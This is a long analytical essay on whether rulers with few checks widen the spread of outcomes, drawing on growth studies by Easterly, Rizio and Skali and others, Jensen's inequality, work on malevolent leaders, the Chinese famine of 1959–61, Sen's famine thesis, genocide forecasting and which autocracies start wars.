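William Easterly, an economist who has long criticised the idea of the benevolent dictator, accepts that growth varies more under autocracy but doubts that rulers are the main reason. If they were, growth should differ widely between autocrats and stay fairly steady during each one's rule. In *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011), he found almost the reverse. In one dataset covering 107 countries from 1952 to 1999, the standard deviation of yearly growth during an autocrat's rule was 5.1 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for autocrats' average growth rates.

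Even the 3.3 points are mostly luck. Many rulers last only a few years, which is too short for good and bad luck to cancel out. When Easterly simulated a world in which autocrats made no difference, their averages still had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Subtracting the variance due to luck leaves a true standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which matches the effect in the 2005 published version of Jones and Olken's study. The two sides therefore roughly agree on the size of leaders' effect and disagree mainly about whether it is large.

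In one of Easterly's comparisons, covering 75 countries with complete records from 1962 to 1999, growth varied more between autocrats (6.5 points) than during each autocrat's rule (5.4 points). A similar comparison using another list of leaders gave the usual result, with more variation during each autocrat's rule than between autocrats. Permanent differences between countries explained less than a tenth of the variation in growth among autocracies, which also counts against the idea that some autocratic systems are reliably good and others reliably bad.

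Economic growth under a particular ruler is therefore weak evidence of how much that ruler contributed to it. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) applied to leaders a method that education researchers use to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. In their simulations, when average growth was one percentage point higher under one leader than under another, the first leader's true contribution was only 0.18 points higher on average. Assuming that all leaders were equally good produced errors less than half as large as using average growth to estimate each leader's contribution.

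Of 646 leaders who had held office for at least three years, Easterly and Pennings found only 44 whose effect on growth they could distinguish from zero. Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore had a positive effect, while Idi Amin and Mobutu had negative ones. Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, was not among the 44, because Chinese growth fluctuated so much and was also high under most other leaders. Dwight Eisenhower was listed as having a negative effect, partly because the method compared him with European leaders during Europe's fast post-war recovery. Leaders of democracies were, if anything, slightly over-represented among the 44.

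Famous examples can mislead about how often autocracies grow fast. By Easterly's count, nine of the ten fastest-growing developing countries between 1960 and 2008 were autocracies, but only nine of the 89 autocracies grew that fast. The successes are also better known. The *New York Times* published about four times as many articles about a typical successful autocracy as about a typical failed one.

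Still, a ruler can cause growth to vary during their time in office. Mao led China from 1949 to 1976, so the collapse during the Great Leap Forward and the recovery afterwards both count as variation within his rule, although his decisions caused the collapse. Easterly's method captures only a leader's steady effect over the whole term, so it misses the effect of a single disastrous act, which is the kind of event that matters most for catastrophic risk.

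The length of the period matters too. Easterly and Pennings estimated that the steady effects of leaders had a standard deviation of 1.35 points in autocracies (including countries that moved between the two systems) and 1.04 in established democracies, a difference that was not statistically significant. The remaining year-to-year shocks had standard deviations of 5.0 and 2.6 points, a large and clear difference. The table, calculated from these estimates and their smaller ones for permanent differences between countries, shows where the extra variance of autocracies comes from. It assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last and that democratic leaders change every four years.

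| Growth averaged over | Share of extra variance from leaders | From permanent country differences | From yearly shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 4% | 2% | 94% |
| Thirty years, a new autocrat every nine years | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Thirty years, one autocrat throughout | 64% | 13% | 23% |

In any single year, leaders explain almost none of the difference between the two systems. Over thirty years, the shocks largely cancel out, and so do the strengths and weaknesses of seven or eight democratic leaders, but those of a single autocrat do not. The standard deviation of average growth over the thirty years is about 1.8 points under the autocrat and 0.7 in the democracies. Replacing leaders regularly also averages over many deciders, but one after another. The last row hardly depends on whether autocrats differ more than democrats. If the standard deviation were 1.2 points for both kinds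 of leader, leaders would still account for 57% of the extra variance.

These figures are rough, and the share due to leaders would be smaller if shocks lasted several years, because they would cancel out more slowly. But the figures suggest that the evidence from yearly growth understates how much an irremovable ruler matters in the long run.

### Poverty, exports and slow recovery

The large yearly shocks in autocracies could come from conditions that would make growth volatile under any political system. Many autocracies are poor countries that depend on exporting one or two commodities, so a fall in the price of oil or copper hurts them more than it would hurt a diversified economy like Germany's. They are also more likely to have civil wars and less likely to have banks that can lend to businesses through a bad year.

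Easterly tested ten such characteristics, including democracy, and each was related to volatility when he looked at it alone. The effect of democracy was no longer statistically significant when he put all ten in the same regression, but it was significant when he included only civil war, population and commodity exports alongside it. The ten characteristics overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate, so Easterly does not treat the insignificant result as evidence that democracy makes no difference. He also noticed that the steadiness of democracies appears mainly among countries near the very top of the democracy scale, most of which are rich. Moving from harsh autocracy to flawed democracy may therefore do little to steady growth.

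Easterly thinks the facts best fit the idea that democracies are better at absorbing external shocks. When export prices crash, a country with working courts and elections may settle who bears the loss without a coup or a war. On this view, having few checks still leads to more extreme outcomes, but because the country adjusts poorly to shocks rather than because of the ruler's own mistakes.

Imam and Temple (2023), in *Political Institutions and Output Collapses*, studied what happens after output collapses. Their data cover 123 developing countries between 1971 and 2016, so the results do not simply reflect a contrast between poor autocracies and rich democracies. They sorted five-year periods by economic growth and political system, then estimated how likely a country was to move from each combination to each of the others. They used a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next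 state depends only on the present one.

Growth was more likely to continue under democracy. Under autocracy, collapses lasted longer, and stagnation could turn into collapse. As an illustration, a collapse with a 30% chance of continuing into each new five-year period would last about seven years on average, while one with a 50% chance would last ten. Longer collapses make the worst outcomes worse, even if collapses are no more likely to begin under autocracy.

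The results don't establish what causes the difference. A country with a weak state, for example, may struggle both to sustain a democracy and to recover from a slump. The model also doesn't show whether one person's decisions prolonged a collapse. But the results are hard to reconcile with the view that autocracies look volatile only because they are poor.

### Unreliable growth figures

Autocratic governments can also lie about growth, and fewer journalists and opposition politicians can contradict them. The economist Luis Martinez compared official growth with the brightness of countries' lights at night, which is harder to fake. Easterly and Pennings report that he found autocracies systematically overstate their growth.

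Exaggerated growth figures make autocracies look better on average than they are, but the effect on the spread depends on which governments exaggerate and when. If every autocracy added one percentage point to its growth rate each year, the spread would not change. If governments mostly hid bad years, the true spread would be wider than the recorded one, with worse slumps. If they mostly inflated good years, some growth miracles would be partly fictional. Exaggeration alone could explain Knutsen's gap only if autocracies overstated their deviations from average growth by about half in both directions. That would require them to report slumps as worse than they were, which a government has no obvious reason to do.

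Honest mistakes in the data are a more serious problem. A poor country with few statisticians produces erratic figures, which look like erratic growth. Easterly found that countries with worse data had more volatile growth, and that data quality predicted volatility almost as well as democracy did. Taiwan and Zaire, standard examples of autocratic success and failure respectively, both had data of the lowest grade. Knutsen used estimates that combine several sources, which reduces such errors but cannot make up for missing records.

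Blattman and colleagues checked whether misreporting could explain the slower growth of personalist regimes and found no consistent sign that it did. They also repeated their analysis with seven other sets of income figures, and the main results changed little. Findings about individual leaders depend more on the data used. When Easterly and Pennings used other growth data, the list of leaders with clear effects often changed.

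Growth figures are least reliable for the worst events. Estimates differ widely between sources for Iraq during the Gulf War, Rwanda during the 1994 genocide and Lebanon during its civil war. Easterly and Pennings left out every year in which income rose or fell by more than 40%, and dropped Liberia because it had so many such years. These exclusions are reasonable for estimating a typical leader's contribution to growth, but they remove some of the disasters that matter most for studying extreme risk.

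## Why the losses might grow more than the gains

Economic growth varies more under rulers with few checks. A country might accept that risk if the gains made up for the losses, but they might not, because a loss could matter more than a gain of the same size or because large losses could happen more often than large gains.

### Diminishing returns, compounding and ruin

Suppose a family has an income of £30,000, and a coin toss would raise or lower it by £15,000. The extra money would pay for holidays and a newer car, whereas the loss might force them out of their home. Their average income is the same with or without the toss, but most families would refuse it.

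Jensen's inequality, a theorem from 1906, makes this exact. If f(x) is the value of an income x, and each further pound adds less value than the one before, then

average of f(x) ≤ f(average of x)

One common choice for f is the logarithm, under which every doubling of income is an equal improvement. On that scale, the coin toss is worth the same to the family as a guaranteed income of about £26,000, so the spread costs them about £4,000 even though their average income is unchanged. The cost grows roughly with the square of the spread, so a toss for £3,000 would cost them about £150.

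Compounding has a similar effect over time. An economy that grows 10% and then shrinks 10% ends at 99% of its starting size, while one that grows 50% and then shrinks 50% ends at 75%. The order makes no difference, because (1 + x)(1 − x) = 1 − x². After ten such pairs, the first economy is at about 90% of its original size and the second is at less than 6%.

But good and bad years don't have to alternate. If each year brings a 50% gain or a 50% loss with equal probability, an economy that starts at 100 is equally likely to end two years at 225, 75, 75 or 25. Three of the four outcomes are losses, but the average is still 100, and the one gain is bigger than any of the losses. Compounding therefore makes the typical outcome worse, while the best outcomes rise further above the starting point than the worst fall below it. This is a reason to avoid a wide spread of outcomes only if each additional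 gain is also worth less than the one before.

Ordinary economic fluctuations lower typical growth only slightly, by about half their variance. With the yearly shocks that Easterly and Pennings estimated, the reduction is 0.13 percentage points a year in autocracies and 0.03 in established democracies. After fifty years, that difference would leave an autocracy about 5% poorer than an otherwise identical democracy.

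Ruin is much more serious because nothing later can make up for it. Suppose each ruler has a 2% chance of bringing about a golden age, which ends with the reign, and a 2% chance of destroying the country permanently. By the time the fiftieth ruler would take office, there is a 63% chance that the country has already been destroyed and a less than 1% chance that a golden age is about to begin. Each ruler is equally likely to cause either outcome, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption that ruin lasts and success doesn't. If golden ages were permanent too, the two endings would be equally likely.

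That assumption is doubtful for single countries. Most recover even from terrible rulers, and Singapore stayed rich after Lee Kuan Yew stepped down. The assumption is much more plausible for humanity as a whole, since extinction is permanent.

### Who seeks unchecked power

Large losses might also be more common than large gains because of who ends up in charge. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that malevolent people often rise to power and have caused some of history's worst atrocities. They use "malevolent" for people with very high levels of at least some of the four traits psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance), psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness and lack of guilt) and sadism. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

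They suggest two ways this selection could work. People with these traits tend to want power more than others do. Also, anyone reluctant to murder or betray is at a disadvantage where rivals for power murder one another.

Even a modest bias of this kind would matter much more for a sole ruler than for a group. Suppose one person in a hundred is ruthless, and ruthless people are ten times as likely as others to win high office. A sole ruler then has a 9% chance of being ruthless. If eleven people win office independently and decide by majority, the chance that most of them are ruthless is about 1 in 5,500. A ruthless leader who picks the other ten could remove that protection. There is no equally obvious reason to expect unusually kind people to win such contests, so selection should raise the chance of extremely bad outcomes more than the chance of extremely good ones.

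Direct evidence for this argument is limited. *The Dark Triad and nascent political ambition* (Peterson and Palmer, 2019) reports a survey in which people who scored higher on Machiavellianism had more political ambition and were more likely to expect to succeed as candidates. Narcissists more often felt qualified for office but were less interested in the work of campaigning. The respondents were students, according to Susquehanna University's account of the research, and few of them will ever govern.

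*The peculiar personality of strongmen* is a 2020 study in which more than 1,800 scholars rated the personalities of 157 candidates in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019, with an average of about six raters per candidate. Observers commonly describe fourteen of these candidates as autocratic, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Donald Trump. The fourteen scored higher than the others on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, even when compared only with other right-wing politicians. However, the raters already knew how the candidates had behaved, so a reputation for autocratic behaviour may have produced the scores. Most of the fourteen also worked within systems that still had some checks on their power, so they are imperfect evidence about dictators.

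Much of the research has the same weakness. *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) found 40 studies of dark traits in politicians. Four fifths relied at least partly on ratings by other people, and half covered only the United States. The traits were associated with good results in some settings and bad results in others.

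Althaus and Baumann acknowledge a related problem with their historical cases. Historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm. They also think extremist ideologies have probably mattered more than personality. But they point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm, which suggests that the individual leader makes some difference. They also list autocrats who ruled relatively well, including Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk and Lee Kuan Yew. Selection may therefore make harmful rulers more likely, but nobody has measured by how much.

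### Bad news and loyal advisers

The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, and the less he knows about how secure he is. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described this in 1998 as the dictator's dilemma. In December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest. He expected applause, but the crowd jeered, and four days later he was dead.

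*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models this idea mathematically. In the model, a popular ruler always receives public support, while an unpopular one receives it with a probability that rises with repression. Suppose the ruler has a 30% chance of being popular. If repression is mild and an unpopular ruler would receive support only 10% of the time, receiving it raises the chance that he is popular to 81%. If repression is harsh and an unpopular ruler would receive support 90% of the time, receiving it raises the chance only to 32%, so he learns almost nothing from it.

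The ruler can then send out the security forces, which takes resources and may be unnecessary, or trust the crowd and risk being overthrown. The danger is greatest at moderate levels of repression. In the harshest regimes, the security forces are so easy to mobilise that the ruler uses them whatever the crowd does. Rulers can also hold elections that they partly control. Winning discourages challengers, even though some of the wins come from fraud. Greater repression therefore doesn't always make a ruler less secure, although Wintrobe's argument implies that it does.

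This model is about whether the ruler survives, and a country may be better off if a bad ruler misjudges the crowd and falls. The same silence does more harm when it hides a failing policy. A ruler who hears that everything is going well will keep good and bad policies alike. With accurate reports, he would still keep the good ones but would have a reason to drop the bad ones.

Rulers may also choose advisers who are unlikely to understand what is happening. In *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011), Egorov and Sonin argue that competent advisers are dangerous to a dictator because they can judge which plots against him will succeed. Rulers, especially weak ones, therefore prefer mediocre advisers who will stay loyal.

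*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2023), by the same economists, extends the argument to whole reigns. In its model, an adviser always receives a warning sign when the ruler is in danger, but a less competent adviser also receives false alarms. Suppose the ruler is in danger 20% of the time. A perfectly competent adviser who sees the sign knows that the ruler is vulnerable and may decide to side with his enemies. For an adviser who gets a false alarm half the time when the ruler is safe, the sign means only a one-in-three chance of danger, so betrayal is too risky.

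Repression makes this worse over time. A ruler who has persecuted opponents can expect them to persecute him if he loses power, so he has more to lose and cares more about loyalty. He chooses less able advisers, his decisions get worse, and he has still more reason to fear losing power. A reign that began with capable ministers can therefore end in a disastrous war. Egorov and Sonin's examples include Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, which led to the fall of the general who ordered it, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

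They say that many personalist dictatorships, perhaps most, end with a disastrous decision, but they support this with examples rather than a count. They also mention cases that don't fit. Francisco Franco appointed competent reformers about twenty years into his rule, and their work prepared the way for Spain's economic boom. Democracies make grave mistakes too, such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, although that war never threatened the stability of the United States. Several studies have confirmed that autocrats trade competence for loyalty, so the first part of the argument is better supported than the claim that their reigns typically end in disaster.

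### Stopping bad policies and good ones

Suppose a government adopts policies that are each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of income a year for ten years. If it never reverses a policy, each one adds or subtracts ten units in total, and the average is zero. If it drops failures after two years, each policy adds ten units or subtracts two, for an average gain of four, because reversing the failures limits the losses without reducing the gains.

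A veto works differently, because the people who hold it must decide before they see any results. If they can't tell good policies from bad ones, they block both equally often, and very good and very bad outcomes both become rarer. Gary Becker, an economist whom Easterly quotes, similarly thought that democracy produced fewer great successes and fewer prolonged disasters than autocracy, because courts, legislatures and the press constrain visionary leaders as well as foolish ones. Ottinger and Voigtländer found that a monarch's ability hardly mattered under a strong parliament, which supports his view.

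*How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) describes several other arguments that checks can block good policies. Investment in roads or power stations leaves less money to spend now, and voters may refuse to wait. According to one account, Brazil's elected governments in the 1950s and 1960s printed money to finance an industrial programme, and could not control inflation because the programme benefited their working-class supporters. Organised lobbies can also win tariffs that make a country poorer, though an autocrat may favour certain lobbies too.

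Comparing kinds of autocracy gives less support to the idea that vetoes hinder reform. If they did, rulers unrestrained by parties or legislatures should reform their economies more, but Blattman and colleagues found no consistent difference in economic reform between these personalist regimes and others. They also note that the boom decades in China, Singapore and Thailand came under regimes with some institutional limits on the ruler, and they found a growth penalty only in regimes without such limits.

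One theory of why some autocracies succeed also depends on removing bad leaders. Besley and Kudamatsu, as described by Easterly, argue that autocracies do best when the ruling elite can dismiss a leader without losing its own position. A politburo that can replace a failing general secretary has a power similar to that of voters in a democracy. Democracies replace leaders only modestly more often than autocracies. In Rizio and Skali's data, the chance of a new leader in any given year is about 17% in democracies and 13% in autocracies. Frequent replacement helps only if bad leaders lose office more often than good ones.

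Unequal wealth could slowly weaken a society's ability to correct its mistakes. In a model by Daron Acemoglu that Rizio and Skali summarise, rich business owners control the government and use it to keep out competitors. This does little harm at first, because the owners are among the most productive people in the economy. The barriers do more harm as new industries appear and talented people emerge outside this group, but the owners have no reason to remove them. An oligarchy can therefore outperform a democracy for a time and later fall behind it.

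### Counting good and bad autocrats

Rizio and Skali also tested whether autocrats who raise growth are rarer than those who lower it. They used data on yearly growth in income per person in 133 countries from 1858 to 2010, and counted a leader as an autocrat if the country scored below 6 on a democracy scale from −10 to +10. This gave them 661 autocrats who had held power for more than a year.

For each autocrat, they estimated how far average growth during the autocrat's rule differed from a benchmark, which was in effect growth under democratic leaders. They called an autocrat growth-positive if the difference was positive and statistically significant, and growth-negative if it was negative and statistically significant. If autocrats made no difference to growth, about 2.5% of them, or 17 people, would land in each group by chance. They found about 22 growth-positive autocrats, which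 is close enough to 17 to be due to chance, and about 45 growth-negative ones, which is too many for chance to explain.

| Test | Autocrats with better results | Autocrats with worse results |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from luck alone | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth, all autocrats | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| Growth, only those in power for over ten years | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Growth, adjusted for the likelihood of a change of leader | 1.6% | 15.5% |
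| Avoiding recessions | 1.5% | 13.9% |
| Avoiding recessions of 2% or more | none | 14.8% |
| Achieving growth above 2% | 2.4% | 9.4% |

The pattern held in most of the variations that Rizio and Skali tried, including adjustments for commodity prices, colonial history and trading partners' growth. In 68 separate estimates, growth-positive autocrats were never more common, to a statistically significant degree, than expected by chance.

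However, a symmetric distribution can also produce an excess of bad autocrats. Growth under autocrats averaged 0.8 percentage points below the benchmark, and moving a bell curve to the left puts more of it below the lower cutoff and less above the upper one. A bell curve can match both of the main percentages exactly if its centre is a fifth of a standard error below zero and it is 18% wider than luck alone would make it. The lower average is more than enough to move the centre that far. If growth varies from year to year as much as Easterly found, the standard error would be about 1.7 points for an autocrat who rules for nine years, which is roughly the average, so a shortfall of 0.8 points is nearly half a standard error.

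The results on recessions are also limited because no leader can do better than avoiding every recession, and democratic leaders already avoid most of the large ones. Even an autocrat with a perfect record might therefore not stand out.

Rizio and Skali then compared growth in the five or ten years before and after these autocrats took power. Growth fell by 6.5 to 9.6 points a year after growth-negative autocrats took power, and nearly all of these estimates were statistically significant. It rose by 2.8 to 6.1 points after growth-positive ones did, but none of those estimates was significant. Rizio and Skali conclude that the apparently successful autocrats mostly inherited growth already under way.

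That conclusion is too strong. The standard errors for the growth-positive group were between 3 and 5 points, so the test could easily have missed an improvement of four points a year, which would transform a country. The leaders in both groups were also selected for unusual growth after they took office, so luck alone would produce some change in the expected direction. The study is good evidence that, under autocracy, results that are bad compared with democracy's are more common than good ones, but it doesn't show that autocracy's bad tail is longer than its good tail after adjusting for its lower average.

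### The case for the good tail

If growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, and is not much lower on average, most of the fastest-growing countries will be autocracies. Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore grew rich under autocratic rule. In China, farm output rose sharply after Deng Xiaoping let farmers work for private gain. These gains went to a great many people, so a few such successes could outweigh many smaller failures.

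Concentrated power can also give a ruler a reason to promote growth. The economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and leaves, while one who expects to stay gains by letting his victims prosper, because he can take a share every year. Rizio and Skali describe a later model in which a dictator who owns a large part of the economy encourages growth for the same reason, and the elite supports him because it gains too. Extreme inequality helps the economy in this case, but only if the ruler expects to keep what he owns.

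Variety has a further advantage when people can copy what works. If a hundred countries each try a different policy and the results follow a bell curve, the best result will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Doubling the spread doubles that distance. The other countries can then adopt the best policy without repeating the failures, so Jensen's inequality favors a wider spread here rather than a narrower one. But this requires many separate countries that are free to choose their policies, and failed experiments still harm the people who live through them.

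Private fortunes offer a similar opportunity on a smaller scale. In the 1950s, the heiress Katharine McCormick paid for most of the research that led to the first contraceptive pill, a project that few public bodies would have funded. If such a gift fails, the donor usually loses only the money, while a success can benefit millions of people, so the possible gains are larger than the possible losses. Some donors also fund work to prevent catastrophes. The argument is weaker for gifts that buy political influence or finance dangerous research, because the possible harm is then much larger than the sum spent.

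Finally, on some moral views, further gains are worth as much as earlier ones. If twice as many happy lives are twice as good, and twice the resources can support twice as many, then value rises in proportion to resources. Jensen's inequality becomes an equality, so an even chance of getting all the resources or none is exactly as good as getting half for certain. On such a view, a wide spread of outcomes does no harm in itself, and concentrated power is bad only if it lowers the average value. It could still lower the average, since Althaus and Baumann worry about a sadistic ruler with advanced technology, whose rule might be far worse than an empty world.

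People who hold this view must also accept some uncomfortable gambles. Suppose humanity could stake everything it has on a bet with a 60% chance of doubling it and a 40% chance of losing it all. If value is strictly proportional to resources, humanity should take ten such bets in a row, because the average outcome is about six times the starting amount, even though the chance that anything is left is 0.6%.

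## Famine, mass killing and war under rulers with few checks

A catastrophe can be almost invisible in growth figures. If a tenth of a country's people starve to death and its output also falls by a tenth, income per person stays the same. Evidence about the worst outcomes therefore has to come from death counts. The deadliest famine in history was in China between 1959 and 1961.

### The Chinese famine

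*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of 16.5 million, 30 million and 45 million deaths, in a country of about 650 million people. The estimates differ so much because demographers have to estimate how many deaths went unrecorded and how many victims would have died in those years anyway.

The famine came during the Great Leap Forward. By then, the government had abolished private farming and banned private grain stores and food markets. Villagers ate in communal kitchens and could not leave to look for food, so they depended on whatever grain the government left in their district.

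About seven people at the top of the Communist Party made nearly all the decisions about how much grain to take from the villages. At the start of each year, they set a target for each province, which divided it among its prefectures, and so on down to the villages. They usually based the targets on harvests from two or more years earlier, because officials needed over a year to verify how much each place had grown. After the autumn harvest, villages handed over the full amount even if that left them with too little to eat. The grain fed the cities, paid for imported machinery and went into reserves.

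In 1959, production per person fell by about 15%, partly because of bad weather and partly because the government had moved farm workers into industry. Meng and colleagues estimate that the countryside still kept an average of 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimate that people needed 1,871 calories for heavy work and healthy child development, and 804 to stay alive. The lower figure is open to question because it extrapolates from a rough minimum for working men, but average supplies exceeded even the higher one. The food must therefore have been very unevenly distributed. Death rates were higher in the regions that grew more food per person, a pattern that appeared only in the famine years.

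Meng and colleagues explain this with an example. Two farming regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of grain. In four years out of five, region A grows 250 tonnes and region B grows 170, but in the fifth both harvests fall by 20%. The government wants all three places to have the same amount on average, so it takes 106 tonnes from A and 29 from B every year, whatever the harvest, and sends the grain to the city.

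| | Food left in a normal year | Food left in a bad year | Bad year, if the government shared the harvest equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 144 | 94 | 112 |
| Region B | 141 | 107 | 112 |
| City | 134 | 134 | 112 |

In the bad year, region A had less grain than it needed, although it grew the most. Its harvest fell by more tonnes than B's, and the government took the same amount as usual. There was enough grain for everyone, as the last column shows.

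To test this explanation, Meng and colleagues compared each province's death rate with the gap between its actual harvest and the harvest planners would have expected from old data. Deaths rose with the gap, and the researchers estimate that the rigid targets account for 32% to 43% of the famine's deaths. Differences in how zealously provinces pursued the Great Leap explained much less. Official harvest figures from those years are unreliable, so the researchers estimated harvests from weather, land and population. To check the death records, they counted how many people born in each year were still alive in 1990.

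Local officials had reasons both to understate and to overstate harvests. Understating them let officials keep grain for their villages or themselves, while overstating them helped officials meet their targets and win promotion. Fixed targets gave the government some protection against underreporting, because a district could not reduce what it owed by claiming a bad harvest. But a district that really had a bad harvest could not reduce what it owed either, and exaggerated harvests could raise later targets.

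The government was slow to correct course because its leaders had made bad news harder to get and more dangerous to report. A purge in 1957 had removed many of the statisticians who estimated harvests. Mao cut the top committee's meetings from twice a week to six a year, and he and his followers refused to believe reports of low production. In July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the possibility of famine at a party meeting in Lushan. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign that punished more than three million party members. That autumn, the government took a 28% larger share of the harvest than it had the year before. Deaths peaked in the spring of 1960, but the government did not respond systematically until the summer. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside, using up thirty million tonnes of reserves and importing more.

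Slow communications would have caused trouble for any central planner, but concentrated power made the trouble worse in two ways. One committee set the rule for the whole country, so its error applied everywhere at once, whereas provinces setting their own levies would probably have made different mistakes. And when a senior minister noticed the problem, he could not force anyone to correct it. A dictatorship can still learn from a famine, though China's government did so only after millions had died. It cut its share of the harvest from nearly 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965. China remained a one-party state and has not had a famine since, despite several falls in production of 5% to 10% per person.

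### Sen on famine and democracy

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a reasonably free press. Journalists and opposition politicians report hunger early, and a government that ignores them risks losing the next election. Famines are also fairly cheap to prevent, because they rarely threaten more than a small part of the population, and governments can pay those people to work on roads or wells so they can buy food. Sen mainly compared China with India, which has had severe droughts since independence in 1947 but no famine close to the scale of China's.

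Sen did not think India had done better overall. In 1989, Jean Drèze and Sen calculated that ordinary malnutrition, disease and poor health care killed about 3.9 million more Indians each year than would have died at Chinese death rates. Over eight years, these extra deaths exceeded their estimate of deaths in the Chinese famine. Elections and newspapers are effective at drawing attention to a sudden disaster but much less effective against hunger that is the same every year. India avoided the extreme outcome without achieving a better average, which fits the claim that sharing power narrows the range of outcomes.

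Sen's claim has some counterexamples. Sudan had an elected government in 1988, when a famine in the war-torn south killed perhaps 250,000 people. Malawi had held multiparty elections for eight years when hunger killed hundreds or possibly thousands of people in 2002. Defenders of the claim can reply that Sudan was hardly a functioning democracy in the south, where the government was arming militias against the population, and that Malawi's famine was not substantial. But if every famine under an elected government counts as proof that the country was not a real democracy, the claim becomes true by definition.

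In 2009, Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer argued that even an elected government may find it politically rational to ignore a famine that affects few of its supporters. They found that famines can kill people in democracies, but they tend to kill fewer than in autocracies.

The worst famines also share an economic system. Of the roughly seventy million people who died of famine in the twentieth century, Meng and colleagues attribute more than 60% to countries without food markets, including the Soviet Union in 1932–33 and North Korea in the 1990s. All of these countries were dictatorships. No democracy has tried to run its whole food supply without markets, so we cannot cleanly test whether central planning or dictatorship did more of the damage.

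### Genocide and political mass murder

In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed about 169 million unarmed people between 1900 and 1987. By his count, democracies were responsible for about two million of those deaths.

Both the numbers and the categories are disputed. Rummel often worked from the range of published estimates, including wild guesses that could raise his totals. His figure of about 62 million for the Soviet Union is several times higher than most estimates historians have made from the Soviet archives. He left out the Chinese famine at first, then added 38 million deaths in 2005 after deciding that Mao had knowingly let people starve. He also raised the toll of colonial rule to 50 million, and several of the colonial powers had elected parliaments. The contrast between democracies and other governments therefore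 depends heavily on which deaths count as killings and who is blamed for deaths in colonies.

Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, examined what makes genocide more likely when a country is already going through a civil war, a revolution or the collapse of its regime. Harff included "politicide", in which the victims are political opponents rather than an ethnic or religious group. Of 126 such crises since 1955, 35 led to genocide or politicide.

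The model has six risk factors: autocracy, severe earlier upheaval, an earlier genocide, an ideology that excludes some group, a ruling elite from an ethnic minority, and little foreign trade. A country in crisis with none of them had a 2.8% chance of genocide. Autocracy alone raised this to 9%, and all six together raised it to 90%. The model identified 26 of the 35 genocides but also gave false alarms for 25 of the 91 crises that did not lead to genocide.

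These chances apply to countries already in crisis, and stable democracies rarely fall into crisis. Partial democracies, especially poor ones, do so substantially more often than autocracies. If they did so more than about three times as often, their overall risk of genocide would be higher than that of autocracies with no other risk factors, even though each crisis would be less likely to lead to genocide.

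Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, found a flaw in the timing of Harff's data. For crises that led to genocide, the data came from the year before the killing began, but for the others they came from around the start of the crisis. A forecaster could not use this method without already knowing which crises would end in genocide. Hazlett repeated the analysis using data from the year before each crisis. An earlier genocide and a minority elite no longer clearly predicted genocide, but autocracy still did. The odds of genocide were about 4.6 times as high under autocracy, compared with 3.4 times in the original model. This makes the link with autocracy more credible, although Hazlett aimed to improve forecasts and did not claim to show what causes genocide.

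Genocide remains hard to forecast because new cases begin in only about 0.5% of country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). Goldsmith and Butcher (2017), in *Genocide Forecasting*, checked a list of the 15 countries, out of 142, that the Atrocity Forecasting Project had considered most at risk for 2011 to 2015. By one measure, the list included four of the nine countries where mass killing broke out, compared with about one for a random list. The project ranked the Central African Republic first, using data that ended three years before the coup that alarmed other observers.

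The Early Warning Project's current ranking, *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025), puts Myanmar, Chad and Sudan first, followed by India. The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities* gives India's estimated risk as 7.5% by the end of 2026. India holds competitive elections, but its size raises its estimated risk because the threshold for a mass killing is 1,000 civilian deaths within a year, regardless of the country's size. Killings by rebels and militias also count. The model's predictors include censorship, bans on political parties and how far political power depends on people's social and economic position. The last predictor is close to the idea that unequal wealth is dangerous, but the project warns that its predictors are not necessarily causes.

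### Which autocracies start wars

Personalist rulers may also be more likely to start wars. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks 2012) classified autocracies by whether regime insiders could punish the leader for a foreign policy mistake, and whether the regime was civilian or military. Civilian insiders who can remove a leader tend to be wary of war. Officers in a junta can also remove a leader, but their training makes them more inclined to see force as necessary and effective. A personalist ruler has nobody to fear inside the regime, and may have reached the top by being unusually ambitious and violent. Weeks found that these kinds of autocracy differed greatly in how often they started conflicts, and that civilian regimes whose insiders could hold the leader to account were no more belligerent than democracies.

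The result for personalist rulers fits earlier research. Peceny and Butler (2004), in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes*, describe previous findings that single-party regimes were somewhat more peaceful than other autocracies and that personalist regimes were more prone to conflict.

The result for military regimes has held up less well. Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, points out that generals tend to gain power in countries whose neighbours threaten their territory, and that such countries would be likely to fight under any government. After Kim adjusted for territorial rivalries, military regimes were no more likely than civilian autocracies to start disputes. Civilian personalist regimes were the most belligerent, which supports the idea that checks on the leader matter.

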